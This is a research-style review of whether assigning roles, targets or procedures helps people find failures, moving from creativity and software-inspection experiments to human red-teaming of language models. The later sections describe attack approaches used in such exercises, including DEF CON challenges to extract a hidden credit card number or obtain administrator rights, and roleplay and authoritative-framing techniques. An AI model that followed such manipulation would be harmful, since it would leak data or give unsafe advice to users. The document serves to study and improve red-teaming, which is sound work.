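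The right amount of structure also depends on the person. Kilgour and Koslow (2009) tested structured thinking techniques on professional creatives, who make advertisements, on account executives, who manage an agency's clients, and on students. Techniques meant to broaden thinking made the account executives' ideas more original, but not the creatives'. The students showed few effects. Kilgour and Koslow argue that a technique only helps people who already know something about the field, and that people who already think broadly gain little from it. By that reasoning, an assigned role would help a pharmacist who has never attacked a chatbot more than it would help an experienced red-teamer.

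But knowledge can also be a constraint. *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* reports two word-puzzle experiments in which experts' knowledge got in their way under some conditions, apparently by keeping their search in an area that didn't contain the answer. A pharmacist testing an AI may look for wrong doses because that is what pharmacists worry about. For such a person, an unfamiliar role might be more useful than one that matches their job.

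### Imagining a poet or a librarian

*The Creative Stereotype Effect* (Dumas and Dunbar, 2016) reports the experiment closest to assigning a persona. In it, 96 undergraduates had two minutes each to list uses for ten objects, including a fork, a trumpet and a carrot. A third of the students had to imagine being "an eccentric poet" as they worked, a third "a rigid librarian", and a third received only the general instructions.

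Dumas and Dunbar counted the uses and scored originality with an early form of embedding distance between each use and the object's name. They summed each student's average distance across the ten objects.

| Imagined role | Students | Average number of uses | Average originality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid librarian | 32 | 60.3 | 7.16 |
| None | 32 | 77.9 | 7.63 |
| Eccentric poet | 32 | 92.2 | 8.03 |

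The poets' ideas were significantly more original than those of students without a role (p = 0.034), and the librarians' were significantly less original (p = 0.011). The poets produced significantly more ideas than the librarians, but neither group differed significantly from the students without a role. In a second study, 105 psychology students played both characters in varying order. They averaged 34.9 uses for five objects as poets and 27.5 as librarians, and their ideas were more original when they played the poet. That study had no condition without a role, so we can't tell whether playing the poet improved their results or playing the librarian worsened them.

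Neither study measured how varied or how good the suggested uses were. Ten musical uses for a shovel would all be distant from "shovel" but very close to one another, and an absurd use could score well.

Asking participants to imagine being a poet may also have done little more than ask them to be original. An instruction to be creative tends to produce fewer but more original ideas than an instruction to list as many as possible, although Feffer and colleagues note that its effect depends on the constraints that come with it. Dumas and Dunbar didn't include a group told to "be as original as you can" without imagining being someone else, so their study can't show what the character adds.

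Later experiments with avatars, the figures that represent people in a virtual world, closely resemble theirs. The 2023 review describes one in which 54 people brainstormed either face to face or through avatars. Those whose avatars looked like inventors produced more ideas, and more unique ones, than people with ordinary avatars or people who met in person. In another experiment, with 61 participants, creative-looking avatars did no better than avatars that looked like the participants themselves, while uncreative-looking ones did worse. The resemblance may itself have helped, since a different study found that people had more original ideas when their avatars looked like them.

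A related finding from 1998 did not replicate. In the original experiment, people who first thought about a typical professor did better on a general-knowledge quiz than people who thought about football hooligans. The original conclusion, as quoted in The Psychologist, was that activating a stereotype "leads to complex overt behavior in line with this activated stereotype or trait". When 23 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,493 people, they found essentially no difference. The poets in Dumas and Dunbar's study had to stay in character while they worked, which is a more direct intervention, so the failed replication doesn't refute that study. But it is a good reason not to rely heavily on a result from 32 students per group.

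Playing the librarian reduced originality about as much as playing the poet increased it, and the uncreative avatars also did harm. Some of the most natural roles for a red team resemble the librarian. A tester who plays a responsible pharmacist may adopt the pharmacist's caution along with the pharmacist's concerns, and ask only the questions a careful person would ask.

A fraudster differs from both characters. The poet role encourages people to be strange but gives them no direction on where to look, whereas a fraudster has a goal and a set of methods. An attacker persona therefore probably affects testers through a different mechanism from the one Dumas and Dunbar studied.

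### What carries over to red-teaming

An attack counts only if it makes the system fail, whereas an unusual use for a fork counts once someone writes it down. In Rietzschel's first experiment, students with more original ideas also tended to have less feasible ones (r = −0.71), and the correlation was almost the same in the second experiment. If attacks follow this pattern, a role that makes testers more original will also make more of their attacks unsuccessful, so they could find more or fewer distinct failures overall. But the pattern may not hold for attacks. Developers train their models to resist familiar attacks, so a strange request might succeed more often than an ordinary one.

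Familiar ideas are also worth more in red-teaming than in a creativity test, because the pharmacy's customers also try what comes to mind most easily. If all three free testers find a failure in the first ten minutes, customers will probably reach it on the first day, and the pharmacy needs to know about it. Originality becomes more valuable once someone has fixed these easily found failures.

The biggest difference between brainstorming and red-teaming is that the target model replies, so a red-teamer sees whether each attempt worked. Brainstormers follow a rule against criticism, with good reason. Diehl and Stroebe found in 1987 that even people working alone produced fewer ideas when they expected someone to judge them. A model's refusal is probably less embarrassing than a colleague's disapproval, but it may still end a line of thought early.

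The assistant's replies also act as cues. An answer about paracetamol brings more paracetamol to mind, much as the sample ideas about food did for Rietzschel's students, and a tester who succeeds with a topic has a reason to stay on it. So free exploration could narrow even if nobody assigns a topic. But a reply can also reveal something that whoever wrote the roles hadn't thought of, such as the assistant's access to a customer's loyalty-card history. A free tester can follow that up immediately, while a tester playing a worried parent has to decide whether the parent would care, and may let it go. The experiments on splitting problems, supplying cues and imagining poets can't show which of these effects is stronger, because none of them gave people a response that depended on their last idea.

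Waiting for the AI's reply may also interfere with idea generation. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx ran three experiments in which people working alone at computers had to wait before entering their ideas, as they would in a group that takes turns. Nijstad and Stroebe later concluded that taking turns disrupts both stages of the search for ideas: activating knowledge and producing ideas. An AI agent that spends several minutes on each task could disrupt its tester's thinking in the same way. Testers could reduce this risk by writing down their next few ideas before sending a prompt.

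Many experiments have found that groups that talk produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, contrary to Osborn's prediction that people would have twice as many ideas together as alone. Still, other people's ideas can bring to mind knowledge that a person would not have reached alone. Based partly on computer simulations of memory, *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* recommends exchanging ideas in writing, alternating between solitary and group work, and mixing people with different backgrounds. A red team could have its members work alone and then read one another's logs, which works equally well with or without assigned roles.

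Testers also have to choose which leads to pursue and which failures to write up. *The Role of Structure and Instruction on Creative Idea Evaluation and Selection* notes that most creativity research covers generating ideas and neglects what happens afterwards. The 2014 experiment by Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe is an exception. It also varied whether people were told to aim for creativity or personal relevance. Both the narrow problem and the instruction to be creative improved people's ideas, but only the instruction led them to select more creative ones. A pharmacy that wants to hear about unusual failures should probably say so explicitly, whatever roles it assigns, because testers who notice an unusual failure may otherwise report a more familiar one instead.

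## Did assigned perspectives find more defects in software and security reviews?

Software engineers have run the closest controlled tests of whether an assigned perspective helps people find failures. Before writing a program, developers usually write a requirements document that lists what the program should do, and reviewers check it for mistakes, or defects. Researchers can plant defects in such a document and count how many each reviewer finds, so they can measure coverage directly instead of estimating it.

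Some reviewers in these experiments read ad hoc, without instructions on how to look for defects, which is close to free exploration. Others use a checklist of questions about places where defects tend to occur, which assigns them targets but no role. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer gets a role, such as the program's user, designer or tester, and a procedure to follow.

### How perspective-based reading works

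In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues had each reviewer work from the document as a designer, tester or user. Designers sketched a high-level design for the program, testers wrote tests for it, and users drafted a manual. While working, each reviewer answered a short list of questions written for that role.

The tester, for example, goes through the requirements one at a time and invents a test that would show whether the finished program meets each one. For every test, the tester then asks:

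1. Does the document give enough information to write this test?
2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Will the test produce the correct value in the correct units?
4. Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently, and would that change the test?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given what the tester knows about the application?

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is required to refuse any repeat prescription requested more than a week early but, ten pages later in the requirements, to accept all requests from registered carers. Someone reading straight through could easily miss the conflict. A tester who writes a test in which a carer asks two weeks early discovers it, because the test needs an expected answer and the two rules require different ones.

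Basili and colleagues expected the benefit to appear mainly in teams. Each reviewer would examine a narrower set of issues in more depth, and the three sets together would cover the document.

### The NASA experiment

Basili and colleagues tested the method on professional software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others in June 1995. Two of the documents described everyday systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, and contained 29 and 27 planted defects. The other two came from NASA's own flight software and had 15 each.

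On a Monday, every developer reviewed one document of each kind using NASA's usual technique. On the Wednesday, each learned one of the three perspectives and used it on the other two documents. Half the developers got the two sets of documents in the opposite order, so that the researchers could compare both methods on every document. Two graders marked the results without knowing which method each reviewer had used.

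The developers worked individually. The researchers then combined the defects found within each possible trio of one designer, one tester and one user, and compared the results with those from every possible trio of developers who had used the usual technique.

| Run | Documents | Found by teams using the usual technique | Found by teams with assigned perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
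| 1994 pilot | Everyday | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994 pilot | NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995 | Everyday | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995 | NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The p-values come from reshuffling the reviewers between groups. There were 3,003 ways to divide the 14 developers in the 1995 study into two groups of the original sizes. For the everyday documents, only one of these gave assigned perspectives a larger advantage than the actual division did.

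The pilot was much less convincing, especially on NASA's documents. The developers had worked at their own desks with the usual interruptions, had no practice on a NASA document, and complained that those documents were too long. The researchers sensibly changed all of this for 1995, but they did so after seeing the pilot's results.

A bigger weakness is that the usual technique always came first. By Wednesday, the developers had done two more reviews and had just received extra training, so they might have improved with any method. Basili and colleagues chose this order because they thought people who had learned a perspective would be unable to stop using it. They also wanted every volunteer to benefit from the training. No group therefore used the usual technique on both days, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from practice.

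The time of day may also have affected the results. On Monday the developers reviewed the everyday document second, when they were more tired, and on Wednesday the order was different. The researchers acknowledge that the change in order favoured assigned perspectives on the everyday documents, where the gain was largest, and put them at a disadvantage on the NASA documents.

The comparison also wasn't with completely free exploration, because NASA's usual technique had developed over years of reviews and relied on recognising certain kinds of problem. The researchers who wrote the three perspectives also prepared the documents and their defects, so even if they tried to be fair, they probably planted few defects that no designer, tester or user would care about. A pharmacy that writes roles for its testers can't assume that the assistant's failures will be ones those roles cover.

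Most of the gain on the everyday documents seems to come from individuals finding more defects rather than from a better division of labour. In 1995, the average reviewer found 24.6% of the defects with the usual technique and 32.1% from an assigned perspective, a significant difference that the researchers hadn't expected. If reviewers found defects independently, this improvement alone would raise a three-person team's coverage from 57.2% to 68.8%. That is a gain of about 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for the simulated teams. Both kinds of team found fewer defects than this calculation predicts, probably because some defects were hard for everyone to find.

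On NASA's own documents, the perspectives overlapped more and individuals improved by only 4 points, a gain that could have been due to chance. Several developers said they were tempted to go back to their usual technique on this familiar material, and one experienced reviewer said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Less experienced developers seemed to follow the procedure more closely, and one welcomed having a single perspective because "I get confused trying to wear all the hats!" Years of experience in the assigned role had little relation to how many defects a reviewer found.

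### Sixty developers at Bosch

For *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) trained 60 professional developers at the German company Bosch Telecom in three runs of 20. In each run, half used an assigned perspective first and a checklist second, and the other half did the reverse, which avoided the problem of order. The developers reviewed pieces of real Bosch software, into which the software's author or another experienced developer had inserted typical defects.

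The checklist had 27 questions, such as whether the program declares every variable before using it. When reviewers were assigned perspectives, each two-person team had a code analyst and a tester. The analyst wrote a description of what each part of the code did and compared it with the specification. The tester made up inputs, worked out by hand what the code would do with them, and checked the results against the specification.

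Teams found more defects with assigned perspectives in all three runs. The reported averages and spreads imply gains of about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points. The 9-point gain was weak evidence on its own (p = 0.10), but chance is very unlikely to explain all three gains together. Between them, the analysts and testers found every known defect in three of the six pieces of software and all but one in each of the others.

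Developers also spent less time per defect found with perspectives than with the checklist in all three runs. In the first run, they spent more time overall with a perspective, an average of 146 minutes compared with 115 for the checklist, but the differences in the other two runs could have been due to chance. They also reported understanding the code better with perspectives. However, 57% named the checklist as the easiest method to use and 18% named perspectives, so a team that lets its testers choose will probably not get the method that finds the most defects.

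Laitenberger and colleagues also questioned the usual explanation for why perspectives help, that they stop reviewers from finding the same defects. If two checklist readers each have a 0.5 chance of finding any defect, together they find 75% of the defects, and 25% appear on both lists. If each reader instead has a perspective that covers a different half of the defects, with a 0.8 chance of finding a defect in that half and a 0.4 chance in the other, the team finds 88% (1 − 0.2 × 0.6). But 32% (0.8 × 0.4) now appear on both lists, so the readers overlap more than before.

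In this example, the team improves because each reader gains more inside their perspective than they lose outside it. Less overlap can also help, as it did for the pharmacy's specialists. To judge whether its roles worked, a company needs to know how many failures the whole team found. It can't tell from how much the testers' lists overlap.

A smaller experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999), favoured assigned perspectives even more strongly. Eighteen practitioners reviewed diagrams of a program's design. Teams with assigned perspectives found 58% of the defects on average, 41% more than teams using checklists, and spent less than half as much time per defect.

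### When different perspectives find the same defects

If perspectives work by directing attention, a designer and a tester should find different defects. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) tested this with 30 engineering students at Lund University, using the cash machine and parking garage documents from the NASA experiment. Ten students read as users, ten as designers and ten as testers, each with a procedure for that role.

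Students assigned to the three perspectives did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly, or which ones. Together they found 24 defects in each document. All three groups found ten of these, while only three in one document and five in the other were found by a single group. Defects that were easy for one group to find tended to be easy for the others as well.

The experiment could have missed a real difference between perspectives, so Regnell and colleagues simulated experiments in which each perspective was better at finding a third of the defects. Their statistical test reliably detected differences of more than 0.3 in the perspectives' chances of finding a defect, and sometimes detected smaller ones. But the simulation had ten readers per perspective on one document, while the real experiment had only five, so the real test was less sensitive. It would probably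 still have detected specialists as distinct as the pharmacy's, whose chances differed by 0.45, but it could have missed smaller differences.

The Lund experiment had no group that read freely, so it doesn't contradict the finding that NASA's developers did better with assigned perspectives. Both results could be true if each perspective makes reviewers more thorough but doesn't lead them to different defects. An experiment with students at Kaiserslautern, one of nine earlier studies that Regnell and colleagues review, is consistent with this explanation. Individuals and simulated teams found more defects with perspectives than with ad hoc reading, but reviewers using different perspectives didn't differ significantly in the classes of defect they found.

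Checklists are harder to beat than ad hoc reading. *An experimental comparison of checklist-based reading and perspective-based reading* (Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2003) compared the two methods using 59 students who reviewed design documents. Individuals found 69% of the defects with a perspective and 70% with a checklist, but simulated teams of three did better with checklists. Since individuals did almost equally well, members of the same perspective team must have found more of the same defects, even though assigning different perspectives should reduce that overlap.

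*Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) reports two replications of the NASA experiment with Brazilian undergraduates, which compared perspectives with a checklist instead of the usual technique. In the first replication, students using perspectives did better on one document, while those using the checklist found more defects in the other. By then, the researchers counted 37 defects in the cash machine document, up from 29 in the original experiment. Even a document with planted defects can contain unintended ones, so the measured coverage depends on which list of defects the researchers use.

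Ciolkowski (2009) statistically combined the available experiments in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* Teams that reviewed requirements documents from assigned perspectives found more defects than teams reading ad hoc, but fewer than teams using checklists. Ciolkowski concluded that assigning perspectives had no clear positive effect overall, and found strong signs of researcher bias.

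The author lists give some reason to take that warning seriously. Oliver Laitenberger belonged to the NASA team, led the Bosch and design-diagram studies, and helped run the Kaiserslautern experiment with Ciolkowski. All four studies favoured assigned perspectives. Regnell's and Sabaliauskaite's groups, which weren't part of the NASA team, got much less encouraging results. This doesn't prove bias, since people who know a method well may also teach it better. And the Brazilian project got mixed results even though it included two members of the original NASA team.

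Some of the disagreement may come from differences in reviewers' experience. Regnell and colleagues describe an experiment at the University of Maryland in which 66 students found more defects with perspectives than with ad hoc reading, though fewer per hour. The benefit was significant for students with little or moderate experience but not for the most experienced. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that perspectives might suit less experienced reviewers because experts in a familiar field sometimes ignore the procedure. This pattern also fits Kilgour and Koslow's results from advertising and strengthens the case that experienced red-teamers will gain least from a role.

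In all these experiments, a harmless ambiguity counts as much as a dangerous error. *An experimental comparison of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin, 2003) examines a different technique, which directs reviewers to the most important parts of a document.

### Attackers, cards and categories

Many red-teaming roles describe attackers rather than stakeholders such as designers and users. The nearest evidence on attackers comes from threat modelling, in which a team lists the ways someone might attack a system, often before the system exists. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) describes a comparison of three methods by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

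The first method, STRIDE, became part of Microsoft's development process. A team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, then searches it for six kinds of threat: pretending to be someone else, altering data, denying responsibility for an action, leaking information, blocking the service, and gaining powers a user shouldn't have. In this report's terms, STRIDE combines target assignments with a procedure.

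Security Cards is a deck of 42 cards for prompting brainstorming. The cards cover the harm an attack could do to people and the attacker's motivations, resources and methods. One card might suggest revenge as a motive and another inside knowledge as a resource. The team considers attackers but doesn't have to take on the role of any particular one, so the cards work much like the cues in creativity experiments.

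The third method, persona non grata, assigns an attacker persona. The team invents an unwelcome user with specific motivations, goals and skills, then works out how that person would misuse the system. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) gives the example of "Mike", a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment and is bitter because the local authority wouldn't hire him. Mike wants sewage to leak into parks and rivers and to make it look like a malfunction. He knows the equipment and can get a radio, so the team considers what he could do by sending false commands to the pumps. The character is based on a real attack in Queensland, Australia, in 2000.

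More than 250people, from beginners to professionals, took part in the comparison. Each team learned one method and used it on either an aircraft maintenance app or a drone, then learned another method and used it on the other system. The researchers compared the threats the teams identified with those that professionals had identified.

Teams that used attacker personas had the most consistent results but found a narrow range of threats. Teams that used Security Cards collectively found the most types of threat, but their individual results varied widely, as did results from STRIDE. None of the methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, and teams using some methods never found certain types.

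Shevchenko and colleagues add that personas produce few false positives, meaning threats that don't match the professionals' list, while the cards produce many. Mead acknowledges that some of these threats may simply be unusual, so the cards may have produced the most original discoveries as well as the most errors. Nobody could try the attacks to find out, but a red-teamer usually can, because testing an unlikely idea on a chat assistant may take only one prompt. The cards' main weakness therefore matters less in red-teaming, provided someone checks the results.

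Whether consistency is good depends on how many teams a company has. As an invented example, suppose each team with personas finds 90% of the threats in the same third of the system and none elsewhere. One team then finds 30% of all threats, and five together find only about 33%. If each team with cards instead finds a random 30% of all threats, five together find about 83%. Real results would be less extreme, but a method that looks reliable for one team can still be a poor choice for five. Giving the five teams different personas would help only if those personas led them to different parts of the system.

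Different characters don't always lead to different attacks. In a later exercise, 108 students in teams of three or four invented attackers for a drone system. The Institute's diagram includes an angry engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, a famous hacker and an activist, who all attack the lead drone by disabling it, taking control of it or interfering with its communications. The Institute grouped threats by target, so similar attacks were bound to appear together. Even so, counting the characters would greatly overstate the range of attacks the students found.

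Mead's team thought the cards and personas complemented each other and later combined them in a hybrid method. But the original comparison had no teams working without a method, so it can't show whether an attacker persona finds more than free exploration. It shows only that a persona gave narrower results than a varied set of cues.

### Does the role or the procedure do the work?

Perspective-based reading gives reviewers both a role and a procedure, while ad hoc readers get neither. A reviewer could follow the tester's procedure, writing a test for each requirement and answering the five questions, without imagining being a tester. None of the experiments above included all four groups needed to find out what the role adds: one with a role and a procedure, one with only the role, one with only the procedure, and one with neither.

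Defect-based reading is similar to giving a group only a procedure. Each reviewer receives detailed instructions for finding one class of defect, such as inconsistent data types, violations of safety properties, or ambiguous and missing information, but nobody plays a designer or a user. This resembles the pharmacy's extra session with targets but no characters.

In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili reported two runs of an experiment, each with 24 participants, who reviewed requirements for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. Defect-based readers, who each focused on one class of defect, found about 35% more defects than ad hoc or checklist readers. They did better on the defects their instructions targeted and no worse on the others. Checklist readers did no better than ad hoc readers. An experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies confirmed the results.

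The improvement is similar to the 30% that individual NASA developers achieved with assigned perspectives on everyday documents, so reviewers can improve by about that much without taking on a role. We can't conclude that the methods are equally good, because the documents and reviewers were different.

Other experiments were also less favourable to defect-based reading. Regnell and colleagues review one study with 30 students in Bari and another with 24 in Linköping that found no significant advantage. A third, with 50 students at Strathclyde, found an advantage for the cruise control document but not for the water-level monitor. A later statistical comparison confirmed that the experiments' results differed by more than chance would explain. It suggested that participants in the two successful studies knew the document's formal notation better, and that Americans were more familiar with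 cruise control than Europeans were, but these explanations could not be tested with the available data.

More detailed procedures don't always help either. In Trondheim, 48 students used either the NASA version of perspective-based reading or one with more detailed instructions. The students with more detailed instructions took longer, reported fewer possible defects and didn't have a higher detection rate. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, students in an experiment by Cheng and Jeffery did worse with procedures that divided a system into inputs, files, inquiries and outputs than with ad hoc reading. But Cheng and Jeffery thought differences in experience had distorted their result.

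The most plausible explanation for the successes is that reviewers had to write a test or describe what the code does, and couldn't finish without noticing missing or contradictory information. A checklist reader can answer "yes" to a question after a quick look. The Bosch developers' reports of better understanding fit this explanation, although no experiment isolated the effect. Assigning roles still helps whoever writes the instructions decide what each reviewer should produce, and it may help beginners remember what to concentrate on.

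A pharmacy could use this part of the method to test an assistant. Before asking it anything, the person playing the pharmacist would write down the correct adult and child doses of the twenty best-selling medicines and the conditions that would make each one unsafe, then compare the assistant's answers with their own. A colleague told only to "think like a pharmacist" might accept a fluent answer that leaves out a warning. The person with the written answers would be more likely to notice the omission, and could probably do so without playing a pharmacist.

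An attacker persona gives the tester less to check the assistant's answers against, because a fraudster has a goal but no specification. The tester can still list what the assistant must never reveal or approve, then try to make it do so. This turns the persona into a procedure, much as the Software Engineering Institute's teams started with Mike's grievance and listed what he might do.

A requirements document is also finite, so someone who writes a test for every requirement has considered the whole document, even if they misjudge parts of it. A language model accepts more possible prompts than anyone could try, so no procedure can take a tester through all its behaviour. Testers can only be systematic about things they can list, such as medicines, features and known types of customer. Those lists may not cover the failures that reviewers of a document would have found just by reading all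 of it.

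## What have human red-teaming exercises shown?

In the first large human red-teaming exercises, the organisers left testers to decide much of where to look.

### What testers chose to attack

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the Anthropic exercise in which crowd workers simply had to make the AI behave badly. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. One type was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to give responses that people prefer. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack successfully than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for the other three types.

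The crowd workers found a wide range of harmful responses, from offensive language to subtler unethical answers that involved no violence, but they covered some topics much more than others. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues later grouped 3,767 of the dialogues by topic in *STAR* (2024). About 21% asked for help with malicious acts, 16% involved creative writing or sexually explicit content, and 15% concerned crime and other malicious uses. Less than 4% concerned medicine and wellness, and only nine dialogues were grouped under online accounts and passwords.

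Crime and sex are probably among the first things people think of when asked to make an AI misbehave, much as Ward's participants started from familiar animals. Early successes may also have kept testers on the same topics. Anthropic reported that its testers rated attacks involving misinformation as more successful than those involving digital piracy. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues cited this exercise as an example of hurried testers sticking to one easy risk area.

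The next well-known exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where 2,244 people tested eight language models. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, each person had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model. Weidinger and colleagues describe the instructions as more open-ended than their own, but the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 set challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to invent a US law, so participants weren't exploring freely. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* contrasts contests of set challenges with live hacking events, in which people get access to a technology and look for any vulnerabilities they can find.

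DEF CON therefore let people choose from a list of challenges, and some were far more popular than others. An even split of the 17,469 conversations would have given each challenge about 830. The credit card challenge got 2,350, faulty mathematics got 1,668, and persuading a model to grant administrator rights got 1,378, which together made up 31% of the conversations. The least popular challenge, with 191, was to show that a model treated a minority group inconsistently because it was overcorrecting for bias.

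This is probably partly because some challenges were easier. A tester who obtains the credit card number knows immediately that they have succeeded, while demonstrating overcorrection requires comparing a model's answers about two groups. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of the submissions on faulty mathematics. But the legal misinformation challenge attracted only 435 conversations, even though judges accepted 45% of its submissions, slightly more than the 42% average for all submissions. Some challenges may also have been more fun. The credit card challenge comes first in the organisers' slides, and if participants saw the same order, many may have started with it.

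If a pharmacy gave its testers a similar list of targets, they would probably concentrate on prescription fraud and neglect confusing labels. Each target on a list gets tested properly only if someone is responsible for it.

The DEF CON participants also invented roles without anyone assigning them. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the organisers' findings, reports that asking a model to play a role or write a story worked well. So did speaking with authority on a topic, since the model might then agree with something false. In that technique, the tester takes on the role. People who explore freely will therefore use some roles anyway, which would shrink the measured benefit of assigning them.

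The DEF CON contest was also poorly suited to counting failure modes, because a participant could complete a challenge by getting one bad response from a model. The following year, the organisers focused the event on reporting flaws in a single model instead of finding one-off prompts that worked on several, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024).

### Why experts may use freedom differently

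In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises. Four tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's Claude 2, and the others were the DEF CON event and Anthropic's crowd study. Most had broad goals, such as finding any harmful behaviour, because developers hoped this would make the attacks more varied. It didn't always, particularly when testers had little time.

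Both crowds favoured easy areas, so they may have left harder ones untested. Subject experts, who had fewer limits on time and computing power, chose different risks and examined them in more detail.

This suggests that free exploration works better with experts, but the experts also had more time, and some had access to versions of a model without its safety measures. Being chosen for their expertise also gave them an unofficial assignment. A company that hires a national security specialist and says "look for anything harmful" can expect that person to look for threats to national security. Experts from different fields who are free to explore may therefore divide the work much as people with assigned targets would.

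Companies shared examples of risky behaviour in only three of the six cases, and only Anthropic released a full set of attacks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many distinct failures the experts found, or whether the extra detail led them to find more.

### How STAR assigned targets

STAR, a Google DeepMind study, is the most thorough attempt to structure human red-teaming. In January 2024, 225 people spent 1,614 hours talking to one of the company's models. They held 8,360 conversations, which averaged about 16 turns and nearly 12 minutes each. Weidinger and colleagues paid participants for their time, so the participants had no financial reason to rush.

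A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with random values. It could set up to five things:

- **Rule:** which part of the company's safety policy to make the model break
- **Intensity:** how hard to push, at one of three levels
- **Use case:** what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information or seeking entertainment
- **Topic:** a subject that the tester chose before starting
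- **Demographic group:** whom the model should insult or stereotype, when the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

In one sample instruction, the tester had to get the model to facilitate access to physically dangerous goods or activities while pretending to use it to gain understanding. The tester was to be highly adversarial, which could mean begging, threatening or tricking the model. A pharmacy could generate instructions in the same way. One tester might gently try to get the model to give an unsafe dose while pretending to compare two products, and another might press hard for the same thing while asking for a step-by-step explanation.

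These five settings mainly assign targets. The use case gives the tester a little of a user's perspective, but "pretend to be looking something up" barely describes that user. None of the settings describes an attacker's motives or skills. So STAR can help show whether assigned targets work, but it provides very little evidence about personas.

Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five settings because people can keep only a limited number of instructions in mind. They also warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such constraints, and suggest giving them the instructions as a starting point. This is consistent with the experiments in which software designers were more original when the same requests were presented as ideas instead of requirements.

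### Did STAR cover more?

Weidinger and colleagues argue that open-ended instructions don't provide broader coverage than STAR's structured ones. To compare coverage, they combined samples of up to 4,000 dialogues from STAR, Anthropic's crowd study and DEF CON, and added conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a company's model for undesired behaviour. They then embedded every dialogue, grouped similar ones into 20 clusters and labelled each cluster by topic.

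Their counts can be used to measure how concentrated each set was. One measure is the share of dialogues in the three largest clusters. Another, which uses all 20 clusters, is the chance that two dialogues picked at random from the same set belong to the same cluster. Higher values of either measure mean less variety.

| Source of dialogues | Three largest topics | Share in those three | Chance that two dialogues share a cluster |
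|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medicine | 55.9% | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's crowd study | Malicious requests; creative and sexual writing; crime | 52.4% | 12.0% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; account security | 42.5% | 9.7% |
| Failures flagged by users | Advice; software and images; refusals and AI training | 54.6% | 13.8% |

By both measures, STAR was the most concentrated of the three exercises. Weidinger and colleagues describe its clustering as low in their main text, but in the caption to their map of the dialogues they describe it as similar to that of the other exercises, which fits the counts better.

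STAR's organisers deliberately concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes, and the testers followed their instructions. The three clusters on gender and race bias, racism, and demographic hate contain 51% of STAR's dialogues, compared with 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of DEF CON's. But as with Rietzschel's questions about food and hygiene, focusing on one topic reduced coverage of others. Only seven of the 3,976 STAR dialogues fell into the cluster on personal and financial data, compared with 494 of DEF CON's 3,883.

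DEF CON's dialogues may be the most varied of the three because the organisers wrote a varied list of targets, so their variety isn't good evidence for free exploration either. Weidinger and colleagues write that the testers clustered in areas that nobody had described as key targets, such as the release of personal data. But the organisers had set a challenge to extract a credit card number, and more people chose it than any other. The clusters on mathematics and account security also match set challenges.

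That leaves Anthropic's crowd study as the only free exercise in the comparison, and its figures are close to STAR's. The two exercises used different models about two years apart, and Anthropic's testers could attack several models while STAR's had only one. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets and did not run a controlled experiment. We can conclude at most that a crowd with a very general goal covered about as many topics as a crowd told to concentrate on a few.

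The clusters also have the weaknesses of any count based on embeddings. They group whole conversations by topic, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so they measure which topics testers explored, not how many failure modes they found. The model's style can affect the grouping. For example, DEF CON's largest cluster contains many refusals.

The conversations in the three exercises didn't much resemble those that users flagged. About 30% of the flagged conversations were requests for advice or recommendations, compared with 1.3% of STAR's dialogues and under 1% in each of the other two exercises. Another 13% involved software or images, a cluster with no STAR dialogues, partly because STAR's testers couldn't upload documents. Many of the flagged responses may have been annoying rather than dangerous, but a company that relied on any of these exercises would have learned little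 about what its customers complained about most.

### What even testing revealed

STAR's clearest advantage over free exploration is that its random instructions spread the attacks fairly evenly across demographic groups, except for a few groups from which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. This let Weidinger and colleagues compare how often the model failed for each group.

They found no significant differences between races or between genders when considering each separately. But combinations of race and gender predicted failures better than race and gender did on their own (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although exploratory tests suggested that this was true of only some groups of non-white women.

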